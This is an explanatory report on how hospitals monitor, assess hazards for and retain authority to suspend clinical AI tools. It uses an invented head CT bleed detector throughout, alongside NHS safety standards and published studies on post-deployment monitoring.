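# Overseeing AI Systems in Clinical Practice: Monitoring and Intervention

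## What the oversight of clinical AI consists of

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to find abnormalities on scans, predict which patients are about to get worse, draft clinical notes and, in some cases, carry out steps of care without waiting for a clinician. Oversight means watching such a system while it is used on patients, and correcting, restricting or stopping it when it goes wrong. In an American Medical Association study described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), two thirds of health care professionals reported using AI in their work, and many clinicians wanted more oversight of it.

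A tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull illustrates what oversight involves. When a patient in the emergency department has a scan after a fall, the software estimates the probability of a bleed and highlights the suspect region. If the probability exceeds a set threshold, the software flags the scan and moves it up the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist reads the images, signs the report and calls the neurosurgeons if necessary. If the tool misses a bleed, the scan stays in the ordinary queue, and a hurried radiologist may take the absence of a flag as reassurance. If it flags a normal scan, other patients wait longer, and after enough false alarms radiologists start to pay less attention to the flags.

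### Counting the tool's errors

Suppose that a hospital does 1,000 head CTs a month and that 100 of them show a bleed. The tool flags 90 of the 100 bleeds and, by mistake, 45 of the 900 scans without one. (The hospital and its numbers are invented.)

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of scans that show a bleed, here 10%. *Sensitivity* is the share of bleeds that the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of bleed-free scans that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 900, or 95%. A radiologist looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the *positive predictive value*, here 90 of 135 flags, or 67%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged scans that are bleed-free, here 855 of 865, or just under 99%.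 Even at that rate, the tool missed bleeds in ten patients.

The predictive values depend on how common the condition is as well as on the tool:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In an outpatient clinic where only 2% of scans show a bleed, the same tool would produce 18 true flags, 2 misses and 49 false flags per 1,000 scans. Its positive predictive value would fall from 67% to 27%, although its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

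The probability scores need a separate check. A tool has good *calibration* if about 30% of the scans it scores at 30% show a bleed, and likewise for other scores. If the vendor halved both the scores and the threshold, the tool would flag the same scans and the table above would not change, but a clinician who read "40%" when the real chance was 80% would be badly misled.

All of these measures require a reference standard, the best available evidence of the truth, such as expert review of the images. A radiologist will find the 45 false flags as soon as they read the flagged scans, but the ten misses are among the 865 unflagged scans. The hospital can count the misses only if someone reads those scans carefully and records the findings next to the tool's output.

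### Who watches, and at what level

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general framework for human oversight, with head CT as one of its worked examples. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany and partly responds to laws such as the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems. The paper defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns and trains particular people to monitor the system and intervene when necessary. In this framework, the test of their work is whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

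The framework separates the *task layer* from the *oversight layer*. The task layer is the clinical work done with the AI system. For head CT, it consists of the reading of the scan, the tool itself, the radiologists and emergency doctors who use it, and the protocols and IT systems around them. The oversight layer consists of the people, tools and rules for monitoring this work and intervening in it. It might include software that records diagnoses for audit, a senior radiologist who reviews them, a clinical safety officer who watches for drift (a change over time in the inputs, the outputs, or the relation between the inputs and the correct diagnoses), and the hours the hospital gives them both for this work. Because the overseers watch the whole task layer, they also have to catch failures outside the model, such as images that never reach the AI server.

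One person can hold several of these roles. A radiologist who uses a tool's flags to choose which scan to read next is working in the task layer, but is overseeing the tool when they reject a wrong flag and report it.

Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels, which for head CT look roughly like this:

| Level | Who | What they watch | When | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
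| Real-time | Reporting radiologists | The flag, score and highlighted region on one scan, set against the images and the patient's history | Continuously, during clinical work | Override or ignore the output, look again, get a second opinion, escalate |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety teams, system designers | Flag rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, processing and reporting times | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates | Recalibrate or retrain the model, change protocols or training, restrict or suspend use |
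| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, adverse event notices, signs of use outside the approved purpose | At periodic audits and after serious incidents | Mandate retraining, restrict deployment, impose sanctions, withdraw certification |

The radiologist at the screen is not enough, because each radiologist sees too few of the tool's misses to reliably notice an increase. Suppose ten radiologists share the example hospital's 1,000 scans equally, so that each sees about one bleed a month that the tool missed. If a change of scanner cuts the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, each sees about two and probably thinks nothing of it. Across the department, misses have doubled from 10 to 20, and someone who adds up everyone's cases has a chance of noticing.

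Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan whose argument The Regulatory Review summarises, thinks current arrangements rely too heavily on the individual clinician who is supposed to review each recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* gives practical reasons to agree: a clinician "in the loop" offers little protection if they lack the time to question outputs, have no reliable way to spot errors, or receive too many recommendations to check. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough independent checking, weakens that protection further.

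### The loop, and what can break it

Overseers at every level repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding what to do, intervening, and monitoring again to see what the intervention changed.

Suppose the tool begins to miss bleeds in patients who have recently had brain surgery, whose scans are hard for such software. A radiologist notices one miss, judges that it endangers the patient and overrides the output (rejects or corrects it). Because an override fixes only that one case, the radiologist also reports the miss. The clinical safety officer collects several such reports, recognises a pattern and works out how much harm it could do. A governance committee then limits the tool to other patients, and the clinical lead suspends its use for the affected group and informs the hospital's digital team and the vendor.

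According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if three conditions hold. First, the relevant cues have to be available to overseers in time to be useful. At the example hospital, a log that stored only the flags would leave out all ten misses. Second, overseers have to detect the cues, which is hard with a cluttered screen or too many alerts, and harder after hours of passive watching, a task that people do badly. Third, they have to interpret the cues correctly. If the monthly number of flags rises from 135 to 180, overseers can't tell from the count alone whether the tool is correctly flagging a run of patients with real bleeds or a software update has doubled the false flags.

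To intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with whoever else is responsible. A junior radiologist on a night shift may be certain that the tool is failing but lack permission to switch it off. The intervention must also be feasible. Suspending the tool makes sense only if the department can do the work without it and the delay and disruption would do less harm than the fault. If the people responsible for preventing harm lack the means to do so, the hospital only appears to have control.

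Human oversight of clinical AI can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which people take the work back when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The second is error detection, in which someone has to recognise a bad output from a system that appears to be running normally. The third is what Gaube and colleagues call synergy, in which clinicians reject the wrong outputs and rely on the right ones so well that clinicians and the AI together outperform either alone. A department with a good plan for outages could manage handover and still be poor at the other two.

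The evidence for the framework is modest. It synthesises earlier research and expert discussion, and was tried out by completing a documentation template for four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head CT. The exercise exposed weaknesses in oversight, such as the possibility in the hiring case that two formally designated overseers might each leave the job to the other. But the paper reports no trial of whether organisations that adopt the framework harm fewer people. Its value for a hospital is that it can reveal gaps in oversight before a patient is harmed.

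### Why approval before sale does not settle safety

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including software, for an intended use, meaning the patients, setting, inputs, users and purpose for which the manufacturer has validated the product. The evidence behind an authorisation is often limited. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices had a linked registered trial, and 3 had a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, 3 had a registered trial.

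A device without a registered trial may still have other evidence behind it, but that evidence is usually weaker. Among the minority of devices whose public summaries gave a study design and timing, most had reached the market on the basis of retrospective observational studies, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Testing a bleed detector on stored scans can show how well it detects bleeds in those scans, but not how a tired radiologist will respond to its flags on a night shift.

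Even excellent evidence about a clinical AI tool would become outdated as the conditions of its use changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists what can shift once a tool is in use: the mix of patients, clinical practice, equipment and protocols, patterns of disease, and the way staff collect data. All of these can change while the model stays the same. For example, opening a stroke unit changes the prevalence of bleeds among a hospital's scans, and a new scanner changes the images. Vendors also release new versions, and the users change as new staff arrive without the training and experienced staff come to rely on the flags.

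Vela and colleagues found that performance degraded over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset from several domains. This statistic is popular, but *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that it does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade. The paper treats decline as a risk that departments should check for, not as inevitable. The same caution applies to a tool that reads head CTs.

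Recalls also show some of what authorisation misses. A *JAMA Health Forum* study, summarised in the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of the 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024 accounted for 182 recall events. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which analysed devices cleared up to July 2023, reports that 5.8% were recalled, a lower share than for comparable devices without AI. That is mildly reassuring, but somebody has to notice a fault before a device is recalled, so a low rate is more reassuring where people are checking for faults.

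### How common monitoring is

Nobody has a good current count of how many hospitals monitor the AI they use. A survey described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found that about a quarter of hospitals were using FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Hospitals now use far more AI, and the survey cannot show whether monitoring has kept up.

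Dolin and colleagues write that 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. The figure comes from a 2024 scoping review in *npj Digital Medicine*, which examined the public approval summaries of 692 AI devices and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them (9.0%). A prospective study is narrower than a surveillance plan, and a manufacturer could well have a plan that never appears in the public summary, so the true share with some plan may be higher. Because the summaries concern manufacturers, the figure doesn't show how many hospitals check the tools they have bought.

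*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) cites a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil does not name the review, so readers cannot check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. Yesil also concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent", which is a stronger claim than the count supports, because researchers writing up a new tool may not describe what the hospital did afterwards. Twelve studies are also a small sample of what hospitals do.

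All three figures suggest that monitoring is patchy, though none measures it directly. Hospitals that want to do better also have little guidance to follow. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2024 scoping review, found 39 sources on how to monitor these systems. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The only guideline among them gave limited advice on which measures to track and which statistical methods to use.

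## Defining intended use, hazards and safe limits before deployment

Someone has to write down what a clinical AI tool should do before anyone can say that it has failed. Suppose the head CT tool doesn't flag a scan with a skull fracture. If the vendor built it to find only bleeding, the tool has worked as designed. But patients are still at risk if the emergency doctors believe that it also finds fractures, and the remedy is to correct that belief. The description also has to cover expected performance, because a flag that arrives after 20 minutes is late only if the hospital expected it sooner.

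### Turning an approval into limits that staff can check

An approval document often states the intended use in a sentence or two. For the example tool, it might read "to help radiologists prioritise non-contrast head CT scans of adults with suspected acute bleeding inside the skull". The hospital has to turn that sentence into criteria that a person or a program can check.

| Part of the intended use | Checkable limit | Where to check it |
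|---|---|---|
| Patients | Aged 18 or over on the day of the scan | Date of birth in the image file |
| Inputs | Non-contrast head protocol, whole head in view, slices no thicker than the vendor allows | Image file |
| Scanners | Models and software versions on the vendor's list | Image file, equipment register |
| Users | Radiologists who have completed the training | Training records, rota |
| Purpose | A flag may move a scan up the list; nobody sends a patient home because a flag is absent | Worklist settings, audit of emergency notes |

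A breast-screening case shows why software versions belong in the table. The Royal College of Radiologists describes it in guidance for UK departments, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). After a routine upgrade to a site's mammography system, the AI tool's recall rate tripled, and it flagged nearly half of all studies. The upgrade had changed the contrast and processing of the images, although the AI itself was unchanged. Staff had to set a new AI threshold for the upgraded system.

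Some limits are harder to check. An image file doesn't usually record recent brain surgery, so a hospital that wants to exclude those patients has to search the referral or health record, or rely on the radiologist to notice. The approval may also be vague. The college warns that regulators do not routinely publish a tool's target population, and cites research by Kelly and colleagues in which suitability for children was unclear for 41% of devices. It therefore makes the hospital responsible for getting explicit written confirmation from the vendor of which patients and uses the model was trained and validated for.

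Makers of automated vehicles similarly specify an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the driving system is designed to work, such as motorways in daylight below a certain speed. A highly automated vehicle has to detect that it is leaving this domain and bring itself to a safe state, whereas an imaging tool may process any scan it receives unless the vendor or hospital has added an automatic block. Intended use also covers purpose, which a description of driving conditions mostly leaves out. For example, a tool meant to decide the order in which scans are read is being used outside its limits if a doctor relies on it to rule out a bleed, even when the scan and scanner are the same.

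### The standards behind a clinical safety case

Once the hospital has written down the limits, it can identify what might harm a patient within or just beyond them. It records its findings in a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals and other organisations that deploy them. Each organisation must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case report.

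Medical device manufacturers also follow ISO 14971:2019, the international standard for managing device risks. It covers harm to users as well as patients, while the NHS standards cover only patients. For a hospital, the main difference is access to the safety documents, as Shahidipour (2026) explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*. A manufacturer may keep its ISO 14971 file private and disclose only the remaining risks, for example in the instructions for use, but it must give the hospital its DCB0129 safety case report. That report lists any *transferred* controls, which are precautions the manufacturer expects the hospital to take. If the report counts staff training as a control and nobody at the hospital reads it, the hazard is recorded as controlled even though the training hasn't happened.

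According to Shahidipour, a clinical lead and regulatory specialist at NHS England, the NHS standards apply to medical software that is part of a health IT system, but not to standalone medical software or software inside a physical device. A tool that reorders the radiology worklist appears to be part of a health IT system, but one that shows its results in a separate viewer may not be, although the same hazards could arise.

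According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the 2018 versions of both standards remain current, and health bodies must "have regard to" them. Shahidipour calls compliance mandatory, which is stronger than that wording. Parliament has since provided for a duty to comply, in force from July 2025, and extended the regime to IT providers from February 2026, but NHS England expects to use these powers only in future revisions of the standards. Its consultation on revising the standards closed on September 11, 2026. In 11 earlier focus groups, participants wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, but they identified AI governance as a gap and considered the means of enforcing compliance insufficient.

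### One hazard, from cause to signal

The *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) of Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys (TEWV), an NHS mental health trust in northern England, sets out how the trust applies DCB0160. The clinical safety officer first reads the supplier's hazard log and safety case, then runs a workshop where the manufacturer demonstrates the system to clinicians, IT staff, project managers and patients or carers. The group breaks the work into tasks and tests each task against a list of prompts, a method called the structured what-if technique.

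For the head CT tool, someone might ask what would happen if the images suddenly looked different. A radiographer might answer that the manufacturer updates the scanner's image-processing software every year or so and nobody tells the AI vendor. The group has now found a cause of the hazard, which is that a scan showing a bleed waits in the ordinary queue without a flag.

Next the group estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* uses this matrix:

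| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Risk ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A rating of 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only when reducing the risk further is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action. For severity, one death counts as major and several as catastrophic.

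The *initial risk* takes account only of the safeguards that such a department would normally have. The *residual risk* also takes account of the new controls. Here is how the completed entry in the hazard log might look:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A scan showing a bleed waits in the ordinary queue without a flag |
| Cause | A scanner software update changes how bleeds appear in the images |
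| Possible harm | Late surgery, death of one patient |
| Initial risk | Major, medium likelihood: 3 |
| New controls | Scanner team announces updates in advance; a radiologist checks the tool's output on the first 200 scans after an update; radiologists read every emergency head CT within an hour, flagged or not |
| Evidence | Change procedure, record of the 200 scans, worklist settings, staffing rota |
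| Residual risk | Major, very low likelihood: 2 |
| Signals | Missed bleeds per scanner each month; longest wait for an unflagged bleed |
| Owner | Clinical safety officer |

The ratings depend heavily on judgement. If the group decides that an unnoticed update could delay treatment for several patients and that more than one might die, the severity becomes catastrophic, the initial rating rises to 4 and it cannot fall below 3, however low the likelihood. TEWV asks assessors to take a typical, real-world view instead of imagining extraordinary cases, since almost any fault in health software could kill someone in theory. That is sensible advice, but two careful groups could follow it and still reach different ratings.

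The controls also differ in how much they reduce risk. At the example hospital, a check of 200 scans would include about 20 bleeds, of which the tool normally misses two. If an update cut its sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it would miss about four, but an unchanged tool would miss four or more about 13% of the time by chance. The check would therefore reveal a large drop in sensitivity but could easily fail to detect a moderate one. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the one-hour rule, which protects patients whether or not the tool works. That rule could delay other urgent scans, and TEWV requires staff to assess each new control for any hazards it creates.

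Missed bleeds are a clearer signal of falling sensitivity than the share of scans the tool flags. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the number of missed bleeds would double, while flags would drop only from 135 to 125 per 1,000 scans, a change that could go unnoticed in a busy month. Missed bleeds do take more work to count than flags, which the software counts automatically.

Before the system goes live, staff trace each control to evidence that it exists, such as a training record or a configuration setting. They then check that they have covered the foreseeable hazards and have a plan for monitoring the system in use. If a risk remains unacceptable after every practicable control, senior management has to weigh it against the clinical benefit, and the safety officer can recommend against deployment. At TEWV, the safety officer writes the safety case and approves it with the chief clinical information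 officer, and two governance groups consider it. The trust updates the safety case at least once a year while the product is in use.

### A child's scan in the wrong queue

The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example of this preparation failing. A busy general hospital uses an AI tool to move abnormal head CTs to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with a bleed inside the skull is scanned, but the tool is not approved for children, so it does not prioritise the scan and the radiologist gets to it several hours later.

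The radiographer had seen the abnormality while taking the scan but had not alerted anyone, assuming that the tool would move an urgent case up the list. This was an easy mistake to make because adult and paediatric scans went to the same list and staff did not know the tool's limits. A scan the tool had never assessed could look just like one it had found normal.

The department kept the tool for adults and changed the worklist so that every child's head CT went straight to the top, whatever it showed. This doesn't require an AI tool for children, and nobody has to remember the age limit. However, it moves children with normal scans ahead of adults with flagged bleeds. In a general hospital that scans two children a day, the delay is small, but in a hospital where half the patients are children, the rule would do little to identify the urgent cases. The college also recommends a second safeguard,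 such as having radiographers report critical findings directly to a radiologist.

In 2022 the American College of Radiology warned the public about an AI tool that had failed to detect a bleed inside a child's skull.

A hazard analysis limited to broken parts could miss the British college's case, because the software and the worklist both worked as designed. Analysts can use *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for unsafe interactions between components that each work correctly, as *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains. They map who or what controls each step, then ask how each control action could become unsafe.

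For example, the action "move this scan to the top of the list" could be missing when a patient needs it, as it was for the child. The tool could mistakenly move a normal scan ahead of a stroke patient's. A flag could arrive too late because the server was slow, or disappear too soon because someone opened the scan and closed it without reading it. The analysts look for causes of each possible failure, which can include a radiographer's mistaken belief about the software. They then write testable requirements. In this case, one might be that the worklist must mark any head CT that the tool has not analysed.

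*From Silos to Systems* (2024) examined how well STPA transfers to AI systems, whose workings are opaque and whose capabilities are uncertain. The study found that STPA helped analysts identify sources of harm in both development and operation, and it produced a guideline for the adapted method. This is evidence that STPA can find hazards, but not that it would find enough additional ones to justify the effort in a hospital that already runs a good workshop.

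### From a hazard to requirements on the model

A workshop may conclude that missed bleeds are dangerous without deciding how accurate the model must be. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, connects hazards to performance requirements. Its stages cover the model's role in the wider system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For head CT, the hazard of a delayed diagnosis might become a requirement to flag at least 90% of bleeds in adults on each of the hospital's scanners. That requirement determines what the test data must contain. If few of the test scans come from patients over 80, there is little evidence that the model meets the requirement for that group.

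The method has limits. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) stresses that such arguments mean little when separated from the wider system and its operating context. A requirement of 90% may be safe where radiologists read every scan within an hour but unsafe where unflagged scans wait until morning. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), AMLAS also focuses on assurance during development, so a hospital needs other methods to monitor the model in use.

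*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system that recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The AI Clinician learned from past intensive care records by reinforcement learning, which trains a model to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The original reward depended on whether the patient survived for 90 days.

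Working from expert opinion and the literature, the researchers defined four hazardous decisions:

- giving no vasopressors and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluids to a patient with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure, a sign of too little circulating fluid
- giving the maximum dose of fluids to a patient with normal blood pressure who already has too much

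They then counted how often each decision occurred at 984,269 points in the records. Clinicians had made one of the four decisions at 21,489 points (2.2%), and the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 points. It did better than clinicians on three of the hazards, but the difference on the third one listed was not statistically significant. The researchers added a penalty for hazardous decisions to the reward and retrained the model. The new version recommended hazardous decisions at 18,929 points, 12% fewer than clinicians.

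The exercise turned a general worry about dosing into testable requirements. The comparison with clinicians is much less reliable. When blood pressure was very low, the clinicians' recorded treatment met the definition of the first hazard 54% of the time. Intensive care doctors are unlikely to have been dangerously wrong that often, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some of the decisions were probably deliberate and that the data still included some patients at the end of life. They did not measure whether avoiding the four hazardous decisions improved outcomes, or use the system on patients. The penalty also discourages hazardous recommendations without forbidding them, so almost 19,000 remained. The study is best read as part of the evidence for a safety case, which would also have to cover more hazards and show how doctors respond to the advice at the bedside.

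### Keeping the safety case open to refutation

Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them usually want the system approved, so they look for evidence that it is safe and stop once they find some. In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as a paperwork exercise and missed key dangers.

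Hospitals face a similar temptation. Concentric, which supplies digital consent software, offers its NHS customers a *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*. The template leaves a blank for the hospital's name but already concludes that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and need no further mitigation "at this time". The product is not an AI system, and a supplier has good reasons to provide a template, because it knows its software and can include a section on the controls that the hospital must put in place, as this one does. But a hospital could complete the template without checking its own wards for hazards that the supplier had never seen. Even under TEWV's more thorough procedure, the safety officer helps to approve a document that they wrote themselves.

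The most promising reply is to write the safety case so that events can prove it wrong. UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, does this with *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a threshold to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false as it stands, and the developers must find out why and fix either the system or the argument.

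For the head CT tool, the hospital might claim that no patient with an unflagged bleed waits more than an hour for a report. The indicator would be the number of these patients who waited longer, with a threshold of zero. A single two-hour wait would refute the claim, even if nobody came to harm and the average reporting time was 35 minutes, and would weaken the support for the residual rating of 2 in the hazard log. Rules the hospital has agreed in advance would determine whether it should also suspend the tool.

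Some developers already connect safety arguments to monitoring in this way. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a systematic review, describes an automotive system, SMIRK, that combines a structured safety case with a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. It also covers work in which monitoring results trigger an update of the safety evidence and a new evaluation. These are engineering demonstrations, so they don't show whether hospitals would do the same with a tool they had bought and come to depend on.

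Indicators can also fail, because they cover only the hazards that someone thought to log, and a project team eager to go live can set thresholds so loose that nothing will cross them. A hospital can guard against loose thresholds by having someone outside the project set them before the first results arrive.

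## Assigning responsibility, authority and legal duties

A threshold for missed bleeds protects patients only if someone checks the count on a set date and has the authority to act on it. Before the tool goes live, a hospital should write a monitoring plan that states who will check the count, when they will do it, and what authority they have. Contracts and the law determine how much of the monitoring the hospital can leave to the vendor.

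### Writing the monitoring plan

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, builds its monitoring around the action that should follow when an AI system has a problem. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework, which has three parts. *System integrity* covers whether the software is running and whether changes to other hospital IT have disrupted it. *Performance* covers whether its outputs stay accurate as patients and clinical practice change. *Impact* covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. For each part, the plan specifies a metric, when to review it, who is responsible for acting and what action to take.

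A plan for the head CT tool might look like this (the thresholds are invented):

| | Metric | Review | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Share of eligible scans that get a result within five minutes | Daily | Imaging IT manager | Below 98%: tell the duty radiologist that the worklist is unsorted, then restore the connection |
| Performance | Bleeds the tool did not flag; about 10 a month expected | First Monday of the month | Clinical safety officer | 16 or more: re-read the missed scans within two working days and ask the vendor and scanner team about recent changes; suspend the flags if the cause is still unknown after a week |
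| Impact | Median wait from scan to report for patients with a bleed | Every three months | Clinical lead for radiology | No shorter than before the tool arrived: change how the worklist uses the flags, or propose retiring the tool |

The threshold of 16 missed bleeds a month in the performance row balances false alarms against the risk of overlooking a real decline. With 100 bleeds a month and an unchanged sensitivity of 90%, the tool would miss 16 or more in about 4% of months, so the safety officer would investigate a false alarm roughly once every two years. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the count would have about an 87% chance of reaching 16 in the first month. The count relies on the radiologists' final reports, so it leaves out any bleed that the radiologist also missed.

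The impact row can reveal a failure when the other two look fine. If radiologists open scans in order of arrival regardless of the flags, even a fast and accurate tool makes no difference to patients. Retraining the model would not help, because the fault is in how the department uses the worklist.

The action is the easiest of the four entries in each row to leave vague. An entry such as "Discuss at the next meeting" does not commit anyone to a specific action. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 scoping review, found repeatedly that monitoring was more useful when hospitals had linked it to a way of correcting the problem. Corrections in the studies it covers included changing which cases went to the model, recalibrating it and replacing it. Retraining should not be automatic, because if doctors act on a warning and prevent the emergency, the warning can look like a false alarm in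 the records, and a model retrained on those records may learn to stop giving it.

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends a similar plan in four steps: list the department's AI devices, decide what to monitor, set up data collection, and act on problems. It groups what to monitor under "people, process and product". *Process* covers whether the tool analyses every relevant scan promptly, and *product* covers whether it detects findings accurately, so these two largely match Stanford's system integrity and performance. *People* covers whether everyone uses the tool as intended. At the example hospital, all three rows of the table could show no problems while emergency doctors sent patients home because their scans had no flag. A quarterly audit of emergency notes, added as a fourth row, might catch this.

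The college's first step also deals with tools that have been installed and forgotten, which a plan for a single tool cannot do. Stanford's framework is stronger on what happens next because it ties each metric to a named person and a set action. A hospital could sensibly use the college's steps to decide what belongs in the plan and Stanford's four entries to complete each row.

The college's advice and Stanford's examples both have limits as models for other hospitals. The advice comes from an expert panel and a public consultation, and covers only imaging. The examples come from one academic medical centre, and Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that cost will be a problem for hospitals with fewer resources. They also warn that departments in a large organisation may disagree about what counts as success. A radiology manager might want shorter waits while the emergency department wants fewer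 interruptions, so the hospital has to choose the impact metric before it sees the results.

### Who can stop the tool

A plan can assign an action to someone who lacks the power to carry it out. To avoid this, the example hospital could divide the powers as follows:

| Role | Powers | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting radiologist | Reject any output, report a fault and, when on call, switch off the flags for the rest of the shift | Cannot lift a suspension |
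| Clinical safety officer | Restrict the tool to certain patients or scanners, or suspend it | Must inform the AI committee within one working day; cannot lift a suspension alone |
| AI committee | Approve the tool, set thresholds, lift a suspension, retire the tool | Other staff need not wait for it before suspending |
| Manufacturer | Repair, update or withdraw the software; warn other customers | Must give notice of updates; has no veto over a suspension |
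| Regulator | Order corrections, restrict or stop sales | Rarely sees one hospital's daily results |

This arrangement makes it easier to stop the tool than to restart it. At this hospital, a mistaken suspension does little harm because radiologists read every emergency head CT within an hour anyway. Leaving a faulty tool running could lead to ten extra missed bleeds a month. Restarting it is less urgent, so the committee has time to check that the fault is gone. A hospital that depended on the tool overnight would need more safeguards around suspension.

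The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model, a safety board that includes clinical, IT and quality leaders, and a set order of responses (pause, recalibrate, retire). *Auditing and Monitoring Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* calls for fixed routes for sending monitoring results to the people entitled to decide. Its framework is a proposal drawn from the literature, so it supports the reasoning behind such routes but doesn't show how well they work. Each role also needs a deputy so that monitoring continues when, for example, the safety officer is away.

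Suppose instead that the safety officer has to investigate missed bleeds but cannot suspend the tool. In March the count reaches 19, and the safety officer can only report it. The IT department won't alter a clinical system without the committee's approval, and the committee doesn't meet for another three weeks. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the tool will miss about seven more bleeds than usual before anyone can switch it off.

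When several people share responsibility, there is also a risk that nobody takes it. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 clinical informaticists, clinicians, computer scientists and legal or ethics experts. Almost all of them knew that models deteriorate, but monitoring was mostly improvised, and important tasks were nobody's responsibility. A medical informatics chief recalled that about five years earlier the hospital had monitored nothing, and that it began with annual checks. A computer scientist described a laboratory system, apparently not an AI one, that produced wrong results for six months. The fault was found only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

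With only 21 participants, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, the study cannot show how common such failures are. All of the participants did some academic research, so small community hospitals were poorly represented. Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan even at large academic institutions. Stanford's framework, published ten weeks later, shows that at least one hospital system now has a structured plan.

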